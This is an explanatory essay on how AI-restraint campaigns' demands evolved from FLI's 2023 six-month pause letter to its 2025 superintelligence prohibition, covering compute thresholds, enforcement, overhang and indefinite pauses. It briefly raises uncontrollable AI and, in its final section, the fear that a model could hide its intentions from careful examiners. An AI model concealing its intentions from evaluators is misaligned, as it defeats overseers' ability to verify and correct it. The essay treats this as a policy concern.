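# From pausing AI to banning superintelligence: how the demands of AI restraint campaigns changed, 2023 to 2026

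## What a call to halt AI development has to specify

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The two demands differ in almost every detail, but the fear behind them is much the same. It is that companies are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control, with consequences that, in FLI's 2025 account, could include human extinction.

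FLI, founded in 2014, says in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its purpose is to steer transformative technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. Three other organisations campaign for a halt of some kind. PauseAI is a grassroots movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, according to its *About Us* page. It wants a pause on the most advanced AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, began in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. It now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem of making such systems reliably do what people want. ControlAI is a nonprofit that seeks a ban on superintelligence and briefs lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and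 Germany.

### Training, compute and the names for powerful AI

A modern AI model is a neural network made up of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the network, not by writing them by hand. A program gives the network an example, scores its answer, works out which small changes to the weights would have improved the score, makes them, and repeats this a huge number of times. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, uses the example of image recognition. The network assigns probabilities to the possible labels for a picture, and each adjustment makes the right label a little more likely next time. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and further training then rewards it for helpful answers and good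 performance on tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but has not been for a long time.

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into this process, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, that many would take something like a billion years.

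Training compute is useful for defining a halt because it roughly tracks capability and a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. For a given design, more training compute reliably improves a model's results on well-defined measures. It is less closely tied to broader abilities, though Aguirre thinks larger runs will almost certainly bring new ones. FLI called total training computation "a good proxy" for power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

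Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for ability over time, however. Better data and algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer calculations, and newer models also gain by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training compute misses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), a team at MIRI, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is a fifth of Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, so a limit set at GPT-4's compute would have allowed R1, even though R1 came out almost two years later and belongs to a generation that reasons much better.

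PauseAI's treaty proposal (2024) guards against this by counting a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters (roughly, weights), uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or has capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. The FLOP threshold is half of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, so it would cover some new models trained with less compute than GPT-4.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. This definition is loose because people's abilities differ enormously, and a machine may be far ahead of them at arithmetic while it lags at something else. Aguirre therefore doubts that there is any one "human level" to reach. He defines "full" AGI as AI that performs at or above top expert level in essentially everything, which no living person does. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in a contract as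 AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion.

Superintelligence lies beyond that. FLI's 2025 statement defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release for the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which FLI's website now dates to March 2026, says "most" instead of "essentially all", which is a lower bar. Aguirre sets a higher one, a system that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. ControlAI defines superintelligent AI by its power rather than its cognitive ability, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". These differences hardly matter on a petition but might matter a great deal in a statute, since a system could meet one definition years before another.

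### The five parts of a demand

A call to "pause AI" commits its supporters to very little until its details are specified. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the subject among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. David Manheim, one of the debaters, complained in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that there is little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that has no details, and asked what a moratorium would include, and when and how it would work. These issues can be divided into five questions.

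| Part | Question | Answers in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the halt cover? | Training above a compute threshold; any system above a level of capability; some research on algorithms |
| Parties | Who must stop? | The leading laboratories; one country's companies; every country |
| Start | When does the halt begin? | At once; on a set date; when a warning sign appears |
| End | What ends it? | A date; a lifting condition; nothing |
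| Enforcement | Who makes sure of it? | The laboratories themselves; national governments; an international agency |

A call to halt AI development has to specify what it would stop, and proposals differ widely on this. In 2023 FLI wanted to stop only new training runs beyond GPT-4, not most research or the use of existing products. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because improving algorithms would otherwise make models below the threshold increasingly capable. A ban on superintelligence sets its limit by capability instead of compute. This fits the worry more closely but is harder to apply, because nobody can tell from the plan for a training run whether it will produce superintelligence.

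The argument for binding many parties to a halt is that a narrower one would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Manheim adds that a halt by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. But a treaty among nearly all states could take years to agree, whereas six laboratories could agree to something in a week.

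A call for a halt also has to specify when it would start, and most campaigners have wanted it to start immediately. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI becomes dangerous. The argument for waiting is that safety researchers learn more from more advanced models, but people may not recognise the moment when it comes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, proposes a treaty in its announcement *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Under the treaty, a pause would begin when governments' AI safety institutes find that the risks have become unacceptable. Manheim suggested in 2023 that every country should immediately pass a law, taking effect in 2025, to ban any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed.

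A halt can end on a set date or when a condition is met, known as the lifting condition. This condition may concern the technology (researchers know how to build such systems safely), institutions (a working regulator exists) or opinion (the public agrees), and these can be met at very different times. Somebody also has to judge whether the condition has been met, so a demand that doesn't name the judge only partly specifies how the halt would end.

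Short demands tend to include the least detail about enforcement. The 2023 letter called on laboratories to stop voluntarily and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The 2025 statement names no enforcer. PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

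### Pauses, prohibitions and the ground between them

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a stated kind of AI development that its authors mean to end, either on a date or when a condition comes true. A prohibition, or ban, is a rule that makes an activity unlawful and has no end date, though it may name conditions for lifting it. Suppose a country wants to halt training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It could do so in four ways:

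- Fixed-term pause: no company may begin such a run before 1 July next year.
- Conditional pause: no company may begin such a run until a new state inspectorate is open and has approved its safety plan.
- Prohibition with lifting conditions: such runs are a crime, and parliament may legalise them only after the national academy of sciences finds them safe and voters agree in a referendum.
- Permanent ban: such runs are a crime, and the law makes no provision for that to change.

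Few serious participants want to halt all AI development everywhere and forever, as is acknowledged even in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, a sceptical commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

The two middle examples are similar, but they differ in legal form and in expectation. Companies can agree on a conditional pause among themselves, while a prohibition needs a law, and the word "pause" implies that work will resume. Both differ more from the fixed-term pause in what happens by default. After a six-month pause, training resumes unless someone acts to extend the halt, whereas with a lifting condition it stays stopped unless someone shows that the condition holds. A lifting condition therefore shifts the burden of action and proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue.

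A conditional pause lasts until its condition is met, so if that never happens, it is in effect a permanent ban. PauseAI accepts this, saying that alignment may turn out to be unsolvable and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". Scher and colleagues expect the halt they propose to last "potentially decades". In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett warned of a considerable chance that society would drift into an "indefinite de facto ban" even if it set out to do something shorter. He pointed to earlier moratoria, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and on some kinds of genetic engineering, that began as temporary and stayed in place. Manheim was less worried, and argued that a moratorium on each dangerous type of model could be indefinite without being permanent, because experts would relax the rules as they became confident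 that particular systems were safe.

A ban with no end date can also turn out to be temporary, because the legislature that passed it can repeal it or enforcement can become impossible. Training gets cheaper every year, and PauseAI itself expects that a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware. Alexander found that most of the 2023 debaters thought any halt would have to be temporary for roughly this reason.

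Labels are a poor guide to what people are asking for. FLI called its October 2025 demand a "prohibition". The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, put the same statement under the heading "Superintelligence Moratorium" in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described it as a call for "a pause". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

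PauseAI's leaders also make the distinction between a pause and a ban less clear. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". They say the goal is that humanity should not build superintelligent systems unless it knows how to keep them safe and under control. This is nearly the same as FLI's prohibition, without the condition about the public.

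## The March 2023 letter: six months without training beyond GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and FLI dated its open letter 22 March. The large companies were already competing openly. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's early signatories, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced "a race starts today" when the company put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. At Google, a manager declared a "Code Red" and introduced faster reviews for new releases.

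FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell, the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. The other signatories saw the text only when FLI asked them to sign it. The letter leaked onto social media before the embargo ended, and for a while the list of signatories included people who had never signed. By 29 March, the letter had more than 1,100 signatories (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). FLI now counts 31,810.

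### The demand, term by term

The letter's whole demand is three sentences long. It calls for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that includes all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange the pause quickly. Nearly all of these terms are open to interpretation.

The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months. FLI set no maximum and didn't explain who would decide whether training could restart after six months. But the headline on Kahn's article left out "at least" and called the demand a "6-month ban", and FLI's own FAQ of 31 March then described it as a pause "for 6 months". From then on, most discussion and criticism was about a six-month pause.

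Kahn noticed at once that the letter did not define "powerful" in "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested a compute threshold in its FAQ, but applying it required knowing how much compute GPT-4's training took, which OpenAI had not disclosed. In the same week, Akhil (2023) complained in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 broke with custom by giving no details about the model. Outsiders could estimate the compute, but a regulator would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to set the threshold exactly at GPT-4's level. Some early press reports quoted a version of the letter that named GPT-5 as a system already in training, but the published text mentions no model after GPT-4.

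FLI insisted on a pause that was public, verifiable and shared by all key actors because it believed that the laboratories would like to pause but were racing under pressure from their competitors. If each could see that the others had stopped, that pressure would disappear. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought a pause improbable, partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep to it. The pause therefore depended on verification, but FLI did not say how anyone would do it.

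FLI was just as brief about its fallback, a government moratorium if a pause could not be enacted quickly. It did not say how long "quickly" was, which governments it had in mind, or whether the moratorium would also last six months. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposed the letter, thought a moratorium was realistic only if governments enforced it, and that government enforcement would be terrible policy.

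### What the pause was for

FLI wanted two kinds of work done while training stopped. In the first, which was technical, laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit how well developers followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system that met them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would meanwhile shift to making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust.

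"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof in a criminal trial and is very demanding for software. In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for it and cited the OECD AI Principles, but these set a much weaker requirement, that AI systems not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Cars meet that requirement, though nobody thinks they are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The stronger standard also fits badly with a six-month timetable, because FLI complained in the same letter that not even the creators of these systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. If that was true in March, it was unlikely that anyone could certify a more powerful system by September.

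The second kind of work was political. FLI listed seven things that developers and policymakers should speed up:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods for recognising synthetic content and tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
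- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

On 12 April, three weeks after the letter's date, FLI published a policy brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause*. The brief has seven recommendations, as the letter did, but with some changes. It replaces "oversight and tracking" of computing power with regulation of access to it, which goes further. It also omits the institutions for coping with disruption and gives leaked models their own recommendation. One sympathetic reader, in a forum post titled *FLI report*, thought the recommendations pointed in reasonable directions but were "far from shovel-ready".

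FLI acknowledged in its FAQ that the governance measures it listed "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped only that the pause itself would get companies to stop racing and coordinate on how to proceed more safely, while the call for a pause built political will for the governance measures. As an early sign of that political will, FLI pointed to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, which had used the letter to press its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles.

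Another answer in the same FAQ makes this harder to accept. FLI told readers who worried that other countries would overtake the leading laboratories that six months was not long enough to catch up. The pause was therefore safe only if it was too short for the work that justified it. Anyone who wanted enough time for that work would want to extend the pause, and each extension would weaken the reassurance about rivals. FLI could have replied that a longer halt would bind the rivals too, since the letter asked all key actors to stop. But that argument would depend entirely on verification and on getting other countries to agree, a weakness that FLI's critics soon found.

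### Asilomar and the other precedents

In the FAQ, FLI also cited the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA as a precedent for a pause. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, and in the early years nobody could be sure that the resulting organisms were harmless. According to FLI, scientists halted their experiments because of the possible hazards, and leading researchers and government experts at the conference then prohibited certain experiments and set rules for conducting the others safely. Great progress in biotechnology followed, and FLI concluded that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and so speed up later research.

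The biologists' halt is a good precedent for the claim that researchers can stop and start again without ruining their field. It is a weaker precedent for the letter's particular demand, even by FLI's own account. The halt led to rules that determined which work could resume, and some experiments stayed forbidden, so it looks more like a conditional pause than a six-month one. The biologists were also stopping their own experiments, whereas most of the people asking for a halt in 2023 did not run the training they wanted to stop. FLI's list of prominent signatories from May 2023 includes three researchers at Google's DeepMind and the head of Stability AI, a smaller developer, but nobody who led OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

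The letter does not mention the 1975 conference. A footnote supports its claim that society "has hit pause on other technologies" with four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. Most of these look more like the prohibition FLI asked for in 2025 than the six-month pause it was asking for in 2023. Eugenics, for example, was not stopped for a fixed term so that safety protocols could be written before it resumed.

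### Early forms of the 2025 conditions

The 2025 statement's two conditions for lifting the ban are scientific consensus and public buy-in. Precursors of both appear in the 2023 letter, in the paragraph just before its demand.

The first of FLI's 2025 conditions, agreement among scientists, has a forerunner in a sentence of the letter that FLI printed in bold and that Struckman and Kupiec call its thesis. It says that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. FLI added that this confidence must be well justified and must grow with the size of a system's potential effects. This is in effect a condition for lifting a restriction, though the letter does not call it one. Akhil's newsletter presented it as a view that FLI already shared with the more than 5,000 scientists who had signed the Asilomar AI Principles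 of 2017. The condition's main omission is who decides whether it has been met. "We" might mean humanity, the signatories or the laboratories, whereas in 2025 FLI at least named scientists as the group that had to agree.

The letter anticipates the second demand, for public consent, less fully. After asking whether to automate away all jobs or develop minds that might replace humans, FLI wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." It didn't say who should decide instead. The word "unelected" suggests that FLI had governments in mind, but a government can approve something that most voters dislike, so the letter stops short of asking for public consent. Still, the underlying objection in both years is that even a company that could build such a system safely would have no right to decide alone that it should exist.

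The letter doesn't link these principles to the end of the pause. FLI moved from the principles to the demand with a "therefore", but the demand doesn't follow from them. If developers should build powerful systems only once there is justified confidence in their safety, they should wait for that confidence however long it takes. A laboratory could have observed the pause, learned nothing about safety and resumed training in the autumn without breaking any term of the demand, though it would have ignored the letter's thesis. On this reading, FLI could get from the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement without a new principle, by replacing the six-month limit with conditions for ending the halt. This is an inference from comparing the two texts, and their similarity alone can't show why FLI's staff chose the later wording.

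### What the organisers expected

Counted from the letter's date, the six months ended on 22 September 2023. That day, Albergotti (2023) published *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, an interview with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and FLI president. Tegmark said, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said many people had been anxious about AI but afraid to admit it in case others took them for Luddites. His key goal was to legitimise the discussion, so that people would feel safe asking whether to continue at full speed or slow some things down, and he was overwhelmed by the letter's success in doing that.

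Some evidence from the spring of 2023 supports his claim that he never expected the demand to succeed, although the letter asks for an immediate pause in its first line and someone whose demand has just failed has good reason to remember it that way. Akhil's newsletter of 31 March describes how physicists of the Manhattan Project urged the United States not to use the atomic bomb to make Japan surrender, and how the government ignored them. The item ends by asking readers how likely AI laboratories are to pause, given the commercial and geopolitical pressure on them. FLI would probably not have printed that question if its staff had been confident that the laboratories would pause.

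Struckman and Kupiec found the same doubt among the signatories. As MIT students that spring, they emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe that anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. All 37 believed that AI was moving too fast, and they wanted to convey that to developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, and these people did not write the letter, so their motives are only indirect evidence of FLI's. The replies do show that many of the letter's expert supporters treated it as a public warning.

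Tegmark's view in the spring seems to have been more ambitious than his September summary, though. He recorded a long podcast interview around the time of the letter. According to a listener's notes (Madhav, *Summary*), he saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to make the necessary changes, and believed that enough public pressure could slow the race. The two accounts are compatible if the stress falls on "immediate". He could have expected the laboratories to ignore the letter in 2023 but still hoped that the argument it started would lead to a real halt later. In that case the pause was a serious aim as well as a way of getting attention.

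The letter did not persuade laboratories to pause. *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (Hurst, 2023) lists what companies did instead, including Meta's release of Llama 2 and Anthropic's release of Claude 2. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) described the pause as "more like a firing gun". A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

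The letter was much more successful at making the subject respectable. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Hurst that the institute had not expected the response it got, which included a citation in a US Senate hearing and a formal reply from the European Parliament. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the letter had helped to make deep fears about AI normal to express. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the letter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed people without it, and the EU's AI Act, which Aguirre counts among the year's advances, was already under discussion when GPT-3 was the current model. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had also undermined their credibility with the developers they needed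 to persuade.

The failure of the pause may not explain why FLI later demanded a ban. If Tegmark, its president, never expected the laboratories to stop in 2023, as his account suggests, the missed deadline largely confirmed what he already believed. The six-month deadline may have mattered more to everyone else, since it gave journalists a date on which to declare that the demand had failed.

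## Objections to a six-month limit

Critics objected to the six-month limit from the day the letter became public. Some thought the pause was far too short, while others feared it would never end.

### Too short by decades

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay that TIME published on 29 March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called a six-month moratorium better than none. He still refused to sign the letter, because he thought FLI was "asking for too little". He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could take at least 30 years, about half the time between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. Six months is about a sixtieth of that. He also thought researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, since a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

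Yudkowsky therefore asked for a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap training compute and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". FLI had left most of these matters open. Yudkowsky specified nearly all of them, but he did not say how the halt would end, writing only that humanity was not ready and was not on track to be much readier soon.

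Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk write, argued at length about the essay's airstrike proposal. One predicted that it would fail and damage the field's credibility with people who might have helped. Another argued that someone who is almost certain of catastrophe, when most experts are not, should be cautious about extreme action. Both objected to Yudkowsky's remedy but did not dispute his thirty-year estimate.

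Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), published that September, gave a better reply to the estimate. She argued that time alone does little for alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in her view years of theory and toy experiments achieved very little. A pause would limit them to testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. If she is right, halting training for thirty years might not produce thirty years' worth of progress. But her argument is weaker against a short pause. Scott Alexander, whose *Pause For Thought* summarised the forum's debate on pausing, asked a handful of alignment researchers, and they told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

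### Why six?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), asked the letter's signatories four questions. He was spending that year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, but wrote for himself. His second question was "Why six months? Why not six weeks or six years?" His third was how anyone would know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than resuming.

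A friend who had signed the letter gave Aaronson one reason for a six-month pause. Academics had written papers about the safety problems of ChatGPT, but the papers became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later. The friend didn't want to throw away the next batch as well. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough time to get papers into AI conferences.

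Commenters under his post were also critical. Adam Treat asked what was supposed to happen in those six months and imagined a partisan congressional committee learning nothing. Henry Kautz, an AI researcher, called it wishful thinking that a government moratorium would stay limited to six months, and expected years of lost research funding in America and Europe. The most useful criticism came from Alexis Hunt, who would have chosen 18 months, long enough for a government to write decent regulation and short enough to force it to finish. Hunt argued that a government would miss a deadline that was too short and have to extend it, and "once you extend it once, why not again?"

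The best defence of the six-month limit is that FLI wanted the pause mainly to interrupt the race and get companies talking, and had conceded that the governance work would take longer. David Manheim, in *What's in a Pause?*, allowed that a voluntary six-month pause could be a valuable signal, if people didn't suspect the companies of carrying on as before and delaying their releases slightly. He thought it neither necessary for building governance nor sufficient to reduce the risks, and called it a distraction, though one that had started to widen what people were willing to discuss. This defence justifies the pause as a gesture, but it doesn't help answer Aaronson's third question, because a signal sent in April gives no reason to think that training is safe in October.

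### More powerful than GPT-4, but where?

In mid-April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an MIT event by video that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, the developer of GPT-4 could have kept to the letter's terms for months without stopping anything. Alexander reported that most participants in the September debate thought companies across the industry would need more than six months of preparation anyway before they began training their next big models.

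Altman had a self-interested reason to criticize the letter, and in May he signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety about the risk of extinction. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the statement didn't ask anyone to stop and so didn't need a threshold.

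OpenAI could have removed part of the vagueness by disclosing how much compute it used to train GPT-4. But any compute threshold FLI set would still have gone out of date, because algorithms keep improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the rate of improvement, which range from roughly threefold to fourfold a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which isolated the effect of algorithms on the price of running models. At a threefold rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with a third of its compute after one year and a ninth after two. Manheim argued that technology would soon outpace any fixed policy, so a moratorium needs a governing body with the power to change its rules.

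### Compute overhang

While training is paused, chipmakers keep making faster chips and companies keep buying them. This accumulated computing power, called compute overhang, could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Companies can then immediately train much larger models, skipping the smaller steps that would have let researchers find and fix problems. Alexander thought this made a simple six-month pause counterproductive.

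The size of this jump depends on the growth rate and the length of the pause. If the compute available for the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, a pause of t years allows a jump of up to gᵗ. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. At that rate, a six-month pause allows a jump of up to √5, or about 2.2 times, and a five-year pause allows up to 5⁵, or 3,125 times. If the largest run before the pause used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, the first run afterwards could use about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after six months or about 6 × 10²⁸ after five years.

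The uncertainty in the growth rate hardly matters over six months but matters greatly over five years. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 times a year, which means a jump of 2.0 to 2.4 times after six months and 1,024 to 7,776 times after five years. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the GPT-4 figure, an increase that took the industry more than two years. So a six-month overhang is small by the industry's ordinary standards, while a five-year one could be 125 times as large as the step from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

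These figures assume that everything behind the growth continues during the pause, which is unlikely. The table gives the jump under other assumptions.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Growth per year | Jump after six months | Jump after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, on the recent trend | 5× | 2.2× | 3,125× |
| Everything except the length of training runs | 3.6× | 1.9× | about 580× |
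| Only the industry's total supply of new AI computing power | 2.5× | 1.6× | 98× |
| Only the performance that a dollar buys | 1.49× | 1.2× | 7× |
| No hardware growth, no better algorithms | 1× | none | none |
| No hardware growth, but better algorithms | 3× | 1.7× | 243× |

The second row excludes growth from longer training runs because developers cannot save up training time during a pause. Epoch AI found that training runs have recently been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The third row uses Epoch AI's figure for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter and assumes that the leading developer's share stays constant. The fourth row assumes that a company spends the same amount after the pause as before it, so its only gain comes from chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI finds is rising by about 49% a year.

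The last two rows assume that a treaty also caps hardware, so that no developer can assemble more computing power than it had at the start. The jump in compute then disappears, however long the pause lasts. But researchers can still improve algorithms on small models. If they kept up the threefold yearly rate for five years, the old hardware could do what would have taken 243 times as much computing power at the start. They probably wouldn't keep it up, because the benefits of some improvements only appear in large runs. Still, such gains explain why Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling to fall over time, and why the team at MIRI later proposed restricting both chips and research on efficient training.

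The table also shows only how much compute could be ready, and companies might be slow to use it. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) contrasts two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause, and in the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie in between, because developers learn from each run how to do the next one. Large runs also take time to organise. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that every tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and deploying the product, and a 3,125-fold jump is about three and a half tenfold increases.

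The best evidence against overhang is historical. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that an outside event had interrupted and that later caught up to where it would have been. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. The war had diverted industry but had also produced the jet engine. Once cars used jet engines, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to the old trend.

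Heninger suggested several reasons why a pause might not lead to overhang. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. Investors and talented people move to other fields while it lasts. A pause in AI also removes one of the main reasons to buy advanced chips, which should slow progress in chips too. His search is decent evidence that overhang isn't the normal result of a pause, but clean pauses are rare in the history of technology, so there were few chances for it to appear. A commenter proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a possible example, because the United States built aircraft carriers rapidly after them. Heninger examined the case but decided that the tonnage data were too unreliable to use.

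The arithmetic and the history make overhang a weak objection to a six-month pause, but it is a more serious objection to a long pause that does not restrict chips and ends all at once. Stein-Perlman's remedy is a compute ceiling that rises gradually. Belrose doubted that real governments would manage a careful phase-out, and a thorough one would be slow. If, after five years of the full trend, regulators raised the ceiling tenfold every year while the compute that companies could otherwise have used still grew fivefold a year, the ceiling would take almost 12 years to catch up.

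### Pauses that never end

Heninger's first reason answers the overhang objection but raises another. If governments don't lift temporary bans, there is no sudden jump, but the pause becomes indefinite. Matthew Barnett made this his main argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that have no fixed expiry date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

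Barnett saw three ways an indefinite ban could come about. A government could legislate one outright. It could regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, as he thought had nearly happened to nuclear power in the United States. Or it could begin with a short pause and extend it. His example of this was Germany, which imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The moratorium became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

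With AI, he argued, a pause would naturally be extended, because the longer it lasted, the more frightening it would be to lift. Hardware accumulates during the halt, and everyone can foresee the jump that will follow, so the government waits and faces a larger jump at the next review. If the fullest version of the trend above held, officials who hesitated to permit a twofold jump in the first year would face a jump of up to 3,125-fold in the fifth. Waiting helps only if safety research or a cap on hardware reduces the danger faster than the overhang increases it.

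Demanding proof of safety would make matters worse. Many people who worry about AI fear most that a system will hide its intentions even from careful examiners. Barnett saw no way to prove a model safe in a strict sense without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside these models. He didn't think companies could meet that standard in six months, and he doubted they could in decades.

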